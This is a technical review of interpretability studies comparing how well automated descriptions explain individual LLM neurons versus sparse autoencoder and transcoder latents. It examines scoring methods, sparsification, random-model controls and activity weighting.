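The structure of the MLP block suggests why output coordinates do so badly. Each of the 4,096 coordinates is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neurons in the layer, and each neuron writes to nearly all the coordinates. If one neuron encoded that the subject is plural, a circuit of hidden activations would need only that neuron, while a circuit of output coordinates would have to preserve the neuron's whole output vector. If the vector's squared length were spread evenly across the coordinates, 41 of them would preserve only 1% of that squared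 length.

These results measure circuit sparsity, not explanation scores. A neuron can be essential to a task and still respond to text with no obvious pattern. When Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23, fewer than one in ten, with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing a group's activations changed the model's answer in five of six cases.

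Output coordinates are still likely to get low explanation scores, because text that activates any of thousands of neurons can change them. The same is true of residual-stream coordinates, which add up the outputs of many blocks. Such coordinates would probably score badly even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, so their low scores on Pythia-70M are weak evidence about neurons. Anthropic, EleutherAI, and Ye and colleagues all scored hidden activations, so their comparisons don't have this problem.

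### Two signs, two meanings

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice, once for its positive activations and once for its negative ones. In one example, a neuron's most negative activations come in passages about Portland, Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive in passages that mention the eastern Sierra, the east coast or the clock offset for US Eastern time.

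How an experimenter handles signs can change the simulation score of a neuron with both positive and negative activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is −8 on "Portland", 8 on "east" and zero elsewhere. If its only description is "American regions", and the scorer therefore predicts 8 on both words, the predictions have a correlation of 0 with the real activations. If the experimenter takes absolute values first, the same predictions score 1. A description of the positive side alone would score about 0.71 against the signed activations in a long text, and separate descriptions of the two sides could each score 1 against the activations on their own side.

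Transcoders tend to make this split automatically. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when a neuron in Gemma 3 4B had matching latents in the dictionary, there were typically two, one for each sign. They recommend counting the two signs as separate units whenever neurons serve as a baseline. It is unclear how much this would raise explanation scores, because there seems to be no published comparison of the same neurons with and without the split. Choi and colleagues found that a neuron's positive and negative activations often have related meanings, so a single description of both may sometimes score fairly well.

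### How many neurons to keep

Keeping fewer neurons on each token has usually raised scores or left them about the same. Paulo and colleagues found a slight gain when they went from 256 neurons to 32. Ye and colleagues found a larger gain when they went from all neurons to ten, though only on some models. Higher thresholds also raised scores in Anthropic's 18-layer model.

These gains differ in size, but the results do not necessarily conflict. The 256 neurons were already less than 2% of the layer, whereas Ye and colleagues started from neurons that are active almost everywhere. Their test also has a larger share of random passages, which are easy to classify when the unit is sparse.

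A small $k$ can also discard activity that a latent would keep. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents that closely copy a neuron and ranked the neuron's activation within its layer when the copy was active. The neuron's median rank was 12 when the copy was the strongest latent on the token, and about 250 when the copy was the 32nd strongest. A top-10 rule would therefore drop the neuron at least half the time even when its copy is the strongest latent. They recommend a $k$ of about 64, which would still miss many neurons whose copies are among the weaker active latents.

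The discarded activity may affect the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour depended on neurons whose activations were too weak for the descriptions to cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect, from informal inspection, that weak activations can be at least as interpretable as strong ones. Their sort test suggests the opposite for single neurons, but it uses one token at a time and could miss a pattern spread over several tokens.

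### Training a better explainer

In 2023, Bills and colleagues found that neurons' scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples. GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, later trained a model specifically to describe neurons.

They first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions each for the positive and negative activations of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring candidate directly. For each sign of all 458,752 neurons, they gave the fine-tuned model 10 to 20 of the most activating passages, had it write 25 descriptions, and kept the one that scored highest. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

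Making several attempts to describe a neuron can raise its score considerably. For one neuron in the last layer, Choi and colleagues show five candidate descriptions with an average score of 0.25. One that mentions technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A pipeline that made only one attempt would probably have classed this neuron as uninterpretable, although its pattern is very simple. The benefit of further attempts falls quickly, and average scores follow a power law in the number of candidates.

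The scorer is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that takes a description and a passage and predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. It was trained first on the real activations of about 2,000 neurons, paired with randomly chosen candidate descriptions, and then on another 2,000 neurons, each paired with its best candidate. Its predictions are used to calculate a top-and-random simulation score over 25 new passages, of which 20 strongly activate the neuron and five are random.

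For comparison, one of the researchers wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons. The researcher saw the same passages as the explainer and could revise each description after checking its score, making about three attempts per neuron. The final scores come from passages that neither the researcher nor the explainer had used to choose a description.

| Scorer | Trained explainer | Human expert | Explainer ahead on |
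|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons |
| Llama 3.1 70B without fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons |

The fine-tuned scorer learned from machine-written descriptions, which might give the explainer an advantage. The explainer's descriptions also score higher than human ones with the other scorer, so familiar wording is probably not the whole reason. Changing the scorer lowers the score of the same descriptions by 0.23, almost four times the difference between the explainer's descriptions and human ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned scorer may learn links between wording and activity that mean nothing to a person. Because scores depend on the scorer as well as the neurons, a score of 0.61 can't be compared directly with a simulation score from another pipeline.

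Transluce's scores look much better than EleutherAI's, in which descriptions of neurons from the base version of the same model did barely better than random descriptions. Transluce split the neurons by sign, made 25 attempts at each description, tested mostly on strong activations and trained the scorer for this task. Any of these choices could have raised the scores, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show which mattered most. Transluce's scores also vary a lot around their average. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the distribution of scores has two separate peaks, with some neurons described well and others poorly.

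Choi and colleagues did not score any latents, which would presumably also benefit from the same treatment. Latents may benefit less than neurons, since a stronger explainer barely changed their scores in EleutherAI's pipeline, but only a test that puts the same effort into both could confirm this.

### Several descriptions per neuron

Even the best single description may fit a polysemantic neuron poorly, so Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each unit five descriptions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activity, convert each passage to a vector that represents its meaning, and group the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating passages.

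Their test reverses the direction of detection. A language model writes new text to fit a description, and the test measures whether the unit is more active on that text than on unrelated text. The score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Single description from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
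| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons with other neurons' descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | – |

The rise from 0.64 to 0.85 on GPT-2 XL greatly overstates the benefit of describing several meanings, because the higher score is the best of five. The last row shows that even the best of five wrong descriptions scores 0.65, since any of the five can score well by chance. The average description in the new set is no better than OpenAI's single one. The correct descriptions still score 0.20 higher than the wrong ones on the best-of-five measure, so they do contain real information.

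The best-of-five score also rewards a neuron for its one best description, whether or not the other four are right. To measure how much of a neuron's activity the descriptions cover together, a scorer would have to use all of them at once. In a detection test, perfect descriptions of $c$ out of $m$ equally common meanings would then score

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The score of a neuron with four meanings would rise from about 0.63 with one description to 0.75 with two and 1 with all four. Latents with a single meaning would not gain from extra descriptions, so comparing the scores could show how much of their lead over neurons comes from allowing only one description per unit.

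Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are more reliably interpretable than SAE latents, the reverse of most other findings. Their table only weakly supports this, because the neurons and latents come from different models and the latents are from the residual stream. The test may also disadvantage sparse units. The printed formula defines the AUC as the share of pairs in which a text that fits the description activates the unit more than an unrelated text, so ties count as failures. A latent that is active on 40% of the fitting texts and none of the unrelated ones would score 0.4, below chance. Under the usual rule, which counts a tie as half a success, it would score 0.7. Neurons in these models rarely tie because their activations are almost never exactly zero. If the code follows the printed formula, this could explain why the Gemma latents averaged 0.43.

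*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions per neuron vary. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into separate conditions, which an algorithm groups by similarity. GPT-4o then revises a representative description from each group for up to five rounds, writing eight versions per round and keeping the best. The score is again the correlation between real activations and those predicted by a fine-tuned Llama scorer. The table gives the range of scores across four layers of each model, with 200 of the most frequently active neurons in each layer.

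| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Both columns use several descriptions per neuron, so this gain comes from better wording. Liu and colleagues give no score for a single description in the same pipeline. Part of the gain may also come from selection, if the same passages were used to guide the revision and compute the final score. Transluce found that selecting the best of 25 descriptions in this way inflated scores by 0.04 on average.

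Llama's neurons received about twice as many descriptions as Gemma's and had lower scores. EleutherAI also found Llama's neurons harder to describe than those of a larger Gemma model. Greater polysemanticity in Llama's neurons would explain both results. But the number of descriptions doesn't reliably show how many meanings a neuron has, because the method clusters descriptions by their wording rather than clustering the neuron's activity. For example, one Llama neuron has six descriptions, but three of them concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code.

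For another neuron, Transluce's method produced a single description: the names of particular American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. Liu and colleagues replaced it with three descriptions, which cover the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so together they describe one meaning at three levels of precision.

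### Groups of neurons

All these methods describe neurons one at a time. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead look for groups of neurons that are active together. They record the hidden activations of one MLP block in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product:

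$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ defines a group by its weights on the neurons, and the matching row of $Y$ gives the group's strength on each token. The weights can be negative, which suits gated neurons, but the strengths can only be zero or positive. The method keeps the largest 1% of the weights in each group, or about 143 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and sets the rest to zero.

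To score a group, GPT-4o-mini describes the text that activates it most, then writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues find the token whose activations are most similar to the group's weights. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average of these similarities for the fitting sentences to the average for the others, so a positive score means that the group responds more to sentences that fit its description than to those that don't.

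More than 75% of the groups had positive scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to typical similarity ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. The groups generally matched or beat latents from public SAEs on MLP outputs, and they beat small SAEs that had the same number of units and were trained on the same text. The groups also consistently beat both kinds of SAE when Shafran and colleagues used the units to steer the model's output.

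The test with descriptions was small. The groups came from 200 sentences written to illustrate 20 concepts, with at most 400 groups per layer. The public SAEs have many thousands of latents that cover the whole range of web text, and their descriptions came from Neuronpedia rather than from the procedure used for the groups. The small SAEs were trained on the same text as the groups, but having so little of it made them hard to train. A larger factorization might find more specific groups, or many more groups that are hard to describe.

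Shafran and colleagues also did not score single neurons, so the result does not show how much grouping improves on them. A group is also not one of the model's own units. The matrix $Z$ is a learned dictionary, and the rows of $Y$ act as its latents. The study therefore compares two kinds of dictionary, one of which builds each unit from a limited number of neurons. The success of this neuron-based dictionary suggests that an interpretable dictionary can stay fairly close to the neurons, although it still has to be trained.

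Scoring neurons one at a time can miss information that they carry as a group. In a GPT-2 model, each day of the week has its own group of neurons. The seven groups share a core, and each also has neurons specific to its day. Strengthening the core raised the model's scores for all seven days as the next word, by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and for "Wednesday" by 0.6, and lowered the scores for the other five days. A core neuron might score well with the description "days of the week", but which day the model predicts depends on the neurons active alongside it.

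## The size of the gap on a common scale

Latents score higher than neurons in nearly every comparison that gives numbers for both, but the size of the lead varies widely. The table below lists the published values. The values from Paulo and colleagues and the human rating of the one-layer model are medians, and the rest are averages or shares.

| Study | Model | Neurons | Latents | Score | Neurons' value | Latents' value | Difference |
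|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one layer | plain | SAE, 4,096 | human rating out of 14 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Bricken and colleagues | one layer | plain | SAE, 4,096 | output effects | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | top 32 | SAE, 16,000 | fuzzing | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | top 32 | SAE, 16,000 | detection | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
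| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | top 32 | SAE, 131,000 | detection | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | top 32 | MLP SAE, 262,000 | fuzzing | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | top 32 | MLP SAE, 262,000 | detection | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | top 32 | residual-stream SAE, 262,000 | detection | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
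| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | plain | MLP SAE, 16,000 | SAEBench | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.072 |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | top 10 | MLP SAE, 16,000 | SAEBench | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.010 |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | top 10 | transcoder, 16,000 | SAEBench | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.018 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | plain | MLP SAE, 32,000 | SAEBench | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.066 |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | top 10 | MLP SAE, 32,000 | SAEBench | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.010 |
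| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | top k | MLP SAE, 16,000 | share a person could interpret | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Ye and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | top k | transcoder, 16,000 | share a person could interpret | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Several other comparisons appear only as charts, including the simulation scores on Pythia-70M, Anthropic's tests of predicted activity, and the sort test by Shabalin and Piotrowski. Latents scored higher in most of them.

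### Correcting for guessing

The raw differences are hard to compare because a useless description earns more in some tests than in others. A simple correction measures each score $s$ from the score $s_0$ that a judge could get without a useful description:

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The rescaled score is 0 when the original score equals $s_0$, the score achievable with no information, and 1 when the original score is perfect. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, $s_0$ is 0.5. In SAEBench, $s_0$ for sparse units is 0.714, the score for always answering "None". Plain gated neurons have no fixed $s_0$.

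| Comparison | Neurons | Latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-layer model, output effects | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, detection, 16,000 latents | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detection, MLP latents | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAEBench, top-10 neurons and SAE | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAEBench, top-10 neurons and SAE | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The correction raises every gap, but the larger of the two gaps on Llama is still about 15 times the smaller, so guessing explains only a small part of the disagreement.

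The correction also doesn't make different kinds of score interchangeable. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent for web addresses with query parameters that scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer easily recognised marked web addresses, but it could not predict which part of an address would activate the latent. Another latent, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because its description identified the right words but was too vague to pick out the right passages.

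### Two results for Llama 3.1 8B

On Llama 3.1 8B, MLP latents score 0.26 higher than sparsified neurons in one detection test and 0.01 higher in the other. The tests differ in the mix of passages, the strength of the activations, the dictionaries, the number of neurons kept, and the models that write and judge the descriptions. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time for Llama's neurons, so any explanation of the discrepancy has to combine arithmetic with experiments on other units.

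The effect of the mix of active and inactive passages follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a neuron's description catches 40% of active passages and rejects 90% of inactive ones, while a latent's description catches 80% and rejects 95%. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages of each kind. SAEBench uses four active windows and ten random ones, as Karvonen and colleagues confirm in their account of the benchmark.

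| Test passages | Neuron | Latent | Gap | Always answering "inactive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active, 100 inactive | 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| 4 active, 10 inactive | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The gap between the same two descriptions' scores is a third smaller on the SAEBench mix. This is because most errors made with the neuron's description are missed active windows, and the SAEBench mix contains few of those windows.

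This effect is too small to explain the contradiction. If a description catches and rejects the same shares of passages in both tests, and scores $b$ with equal numbers, its SAEBench score is at most

$$\frac{4b + 3}{7}$$

It reaches this maximum when there are no false alarms. For Llama's top-10 neurons to average 0.807, $b$ would have to average at least 0.66. In the test by Paulo and colleagues, a quarter of the top-32 neurons scored 0.50 or less on detection, half 0.53 or less, and three quarters 0.59 or less. Even if every neuron in the best quarter had scored perfectly, the average could not reach 0.66.

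The latents' scores are much easier to reconcile. Classifying 73% of active passages and 85% of inactive ones correctly gives a score of 0.79 on one mix of passages and 0.82 on the other, close to the published values. The main puzzle is therefore why neurons score so much higher in SAEBench.

### Strong and weak activations

The most likely explanation is the strength of the sampled activations. Paulo and colleagues take only a tenth of their active test passages from the strongest tenth of a unit's activity. In SAEBench, half the active windows surround the strongest activations, and the sampling of the rest also favours strong activations.

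Evidence from Gemma 3 4B, though not from Llama, suggests that this matters more for neurons than for latents. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the sort test, neurons matched transcoder latents on their strongest activations but scored lower when they sampled the whole range. Paulo and colleagues found that latent descriptions work less well for identifying weak activity than strong activity, especially when the explainer is given only the passages with the strongest activations. They did not publish the same breakdown for neurons.

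An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a neuron's description matches 80% of the strongest tenth of the passages that activate it, but only 10% of the rest. It also matches 10% of inactive passages, so it can't distinguish weaker activations from inactivity. A latent's description matches the same shares of the strongest tenth and of inactive passages, but it matches 65% of the rest. For both units, the strongest tenth contains 40% of the total activation.

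With equal sampling across the range, the neuron's description catches 17% of active passages and the latent's catches 66.5%. Under SAEBench's importance weighting, the figures are 38% and 71%, and both descriptions catch 80% of the two strongest windows.

| Sampling and mix | Neuron | Latent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal tenths, half the passages active | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| SAEBench | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

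These numbers come close to both published results for neurons, even though the units and their descriptions are unchanged. They show that the strength and mix of the passages could together remove about four fifths of the gap, but they do not prove that Llama's neurons behave this way.

The explainer's description also depends on how strongly its example passages activate the latent or neuron. SAEBench gives it mostly strong activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues give it passages from the whole range. For their latent about food and leftovers, a description based on the strongest passages scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing, while one based on the whole range scored 0.54 and 0.57. On average, though, descriptions of latents scored slightly higher with the wider sample. Descriptions of neurons might not, since much of a neuron's weak activity may have no pattern.

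### Sparsity, dictionaries and judges

Keeping fewer neurons probably also raises their scores. Ye and colleagues keep 10 neurons on each token, while Paulo and colleagues keep at least 32. Going from 32 to 10 removes more than two thirds of the neurons' activity, mostly the weaker part. In the invented example, if the strongest tenth is kept in full, it makes up about a third of the remaining activity, and the neuron's score with equal sampling rises from 0.54 to about 0.61.

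The direct evidence on $k$, the number of neurons kept, is mixed. On Llama, reducing $k$ from 256 to 32 removed seven eighths of the activity but left the median detection score at 0.53. On Gemma 2 2B, keeping more neurons lowered the SAEBench score. Neither study tests the top 10 neurons with equal sampling across their range, which would help settle the question.

Differences between the dictionaries can explain only a modest part of the gap. The Llama dictionary that Paulo and colleagues used has about eight times as many latents as the one Ye and colleagues used. On Gemma 2 9B, an eightfold increase raised the detection median by 0.04. Paulo and colleagues also tested their Llama latents on the text collection they had used to train the dictionary. For Gemma, whose dictionaries came from elsewhere, switching to text closer to the training data raised detection from 0.74 to 0.76. If both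 effects carry over to Llama and add up, they account for about 0.06 of the 0.26 gap. This estimate is inferred from another model and covers only the latents' side of the comparison.

The effect of the choice of explainer and scorer is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o for both, and Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B. On Gemma's latents, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer left the median fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.72. Replacing the explainer with Claude changed each median by at most 0.01.

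These small effects on latents do not rule out a larger effect on neurons. Transluce found that repeated attempts could turn a nearly useless description of a neuron into a very good one. Detection and fuzzing can also miss differences between explainers. On 100 latents, descriptions written by people scored about the same as Llama 3.1 70B's on both tests, but their median simulation score was 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama's. A better explainer might therefore have raised the neurons' scores in SAEBench, but no experiment shows by how much.

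The two results for Llama seem to reflect different parts of a neuron's activity. Its strongest positive activations may be nearly as easy to describe as a latent's, while its broader activity is much harder. This explanation is consistent with the sort test, but only an experiment on the same Llama neurons could confirm it.

### Subtracting a control

Another way to compare the studies is to subtract a baseline, the score of units that should have little to explain. In Ye and colleagues' study, neurons in models with random weights averaged 0.679 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.656 for Llama. In Paulo and colleagues' study, an SAE with random directions had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The table gives the scores after subtracting these baselines.

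| Test | Sparsified neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing, 16,000 latents | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B, detection, 16,000 latents | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing, MLP latents | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detection, MLP latents | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAEBench | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAEBench | 0.151 | 0.161 |

Subtracting the control's score from the scores of both latents and neurons leaves the difference between them unchanged but alters its relative size. In SAEBench, the neurons' lead over the control is at least 90% as large as the latents' lead. On Gemma 2 9B it is about a third as large, and on Llama in EleutherAI's pipeline the neurons have no lead over the control.

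Of the two controls, the random SAE is sparse and reads from a trained model, though probably not Llama, while the random neurons are dense and come from an untrained model. The random neurons score below 0.714, the score for always answering "None". With 0.714 as the baseline for Llama in SAEBench, the top-10 neurons score 0.093 above it and the SAE latents 0.103 above it. The neurons' margin is still 90% of the latents' margin, but both margins are now smaller.

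Neither control shows how much a trained dictionary can score when the model beneath it has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate TopK SAE on the residual stream at each chosen layer, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. They compared the trained model with three random versions:

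- the model's weights at the start of training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained token embeddings, the vectors through which words enter and leave the model.

As a further control, the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The reported score is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

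On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlap across the layers, while the noise control stays close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues report the scores only in plots, but because they overlap, subtracting the random versions' scores from the trained model's would leave little or nothing. The random versions scored relatively low on Pythia-70M, so the problem is worse in larger models. Detection gave similar results to fuzzing.

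When the noise control gives each occurrence of a word an unrelated vector, the latents become almost impossible to describe. This supports the idea that the random models' scores come from latents for particular words. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input and may make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

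The latents of trained and random models do differ in ways that the score misses. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_v$ of its total activation that falls on each vocabulary token $v$ in its strongest passages, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, which suggests that later latents respond to something broader than a particular word. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. A high fuzzing score can therefore come from a latent for one word or a latent for an abstract topic, and only the topic latent is likely to depend on what the model has learned.

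This matters for the comparison with neurons because training seems to raise neurons' scores more than latents' scores. In SAEBench, plain neurons in trained Llama scored 0.095 higher than those in the random version, and the difference for Gemma 2 2B was 0.031. On the largest Pythia model, training made little difference to the latents' fuzzing scores. Subtracting a matched control's score from each side could therefore reduce the latents' lead or even reverse it. However, these figures come from different tests and models, so they do not show that neurons represent more of what a model has learned.

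Such a comparison needs scores for neurons and latents from both a trained model and a random copy. Bricken and colleagues scored three of these four groups for their one-layer model, but not the neurons of the shuffled copy.

### Randomising part of the dictionary

A newer control leaves the language model intact and restricts what the dictionary can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 74,000 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini described 200 of these restricted latents and 200 fully trained ones, and classified 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each. The restricted latents averaged 0.88, and the fully trained ones averaged 0.90.

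Subtraction would leave only 0.02 of the latents' score, which greatly understates what the fully trained SAE learned. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so a decoder direction that starts perpendicular to a meaningful one can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. More importantly, the score depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in this version it trained freely, so restricting the decoder barely affects what the test measures.

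A stricter version froze the encoder at random values and trained only the decoder and the activation thresholds. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is far fewer than one would expect of a dictionary averaging 0.90, but more than one would expect from EleutherAI's pipeline, where three quarters of a random SAE's latents scored 0.59 or less on detection. Both tests use equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so that ratio cannot explain the difference. Learned thresholds may help explain it, as may descriptions based only on the strongest passages. The right amount to subtract therefore depends on both the test and what the experimenter randomises.

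Korznikov and colleagues did not score neurons, so their results do not weaken the claim that a latent's activity is easier to describe than a neuron's.

### Weighting units by their activity

The averages in the first table give every scored unit the same weight. A latent active on one token in a million counts as much as one active on one token in a hundred, although the second is active 10,000 times as often. If $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which unit $i$ is active and $s_i$ is its score, an average weighted by activity would be

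$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The equally weighted and activity-weighted averages can differ a great deal because some latents are much more active than others. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski identify as copies of single neurons make up about 13% of the latents that are ever active but account for 64% of all activations. If the copies scored 0.70 and the other latents 0.85, the equally weighted average would be 0.83 and the activity-weighted average 0.75. If the scores were swapped, the averages would be 0.72 and 0.80. Either difference is about eight times the gap between SAE latents and top-10 neurons in SAEBench.

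Weighting might lower the latents' average. Many rare latents respond to a specific word or phrase, which is easy to describe, and Karvonen and colleagues mention uninterpretable high-frequency latents as a known problem with SAEs. But a frequent latent can also have a simple meaning, such as a common punctuation mark. Weighting would change the neurons' average too, so the gap could widen or narrow.

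Frequency is also only a rough measure of how much a unit contributes to the model's computation. A better weight would include how strongly the unit is active and how much it changes the model's output. For a neuron, one could multiply its average absolute activation by the length of its output vector, and for a latent, its average activation by the length of its decoder direction. This weight would still not account for whether later layers use the change.

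The right weights depend on what the descriptions are for. Counting each latent once makes sense for cataloguing a dictionary's contents. But someone trying to understand how a model processes a particular passage will mostly encounter the frequently active units, so a weighted average would be more informative. None of the studies in the first table reports one.
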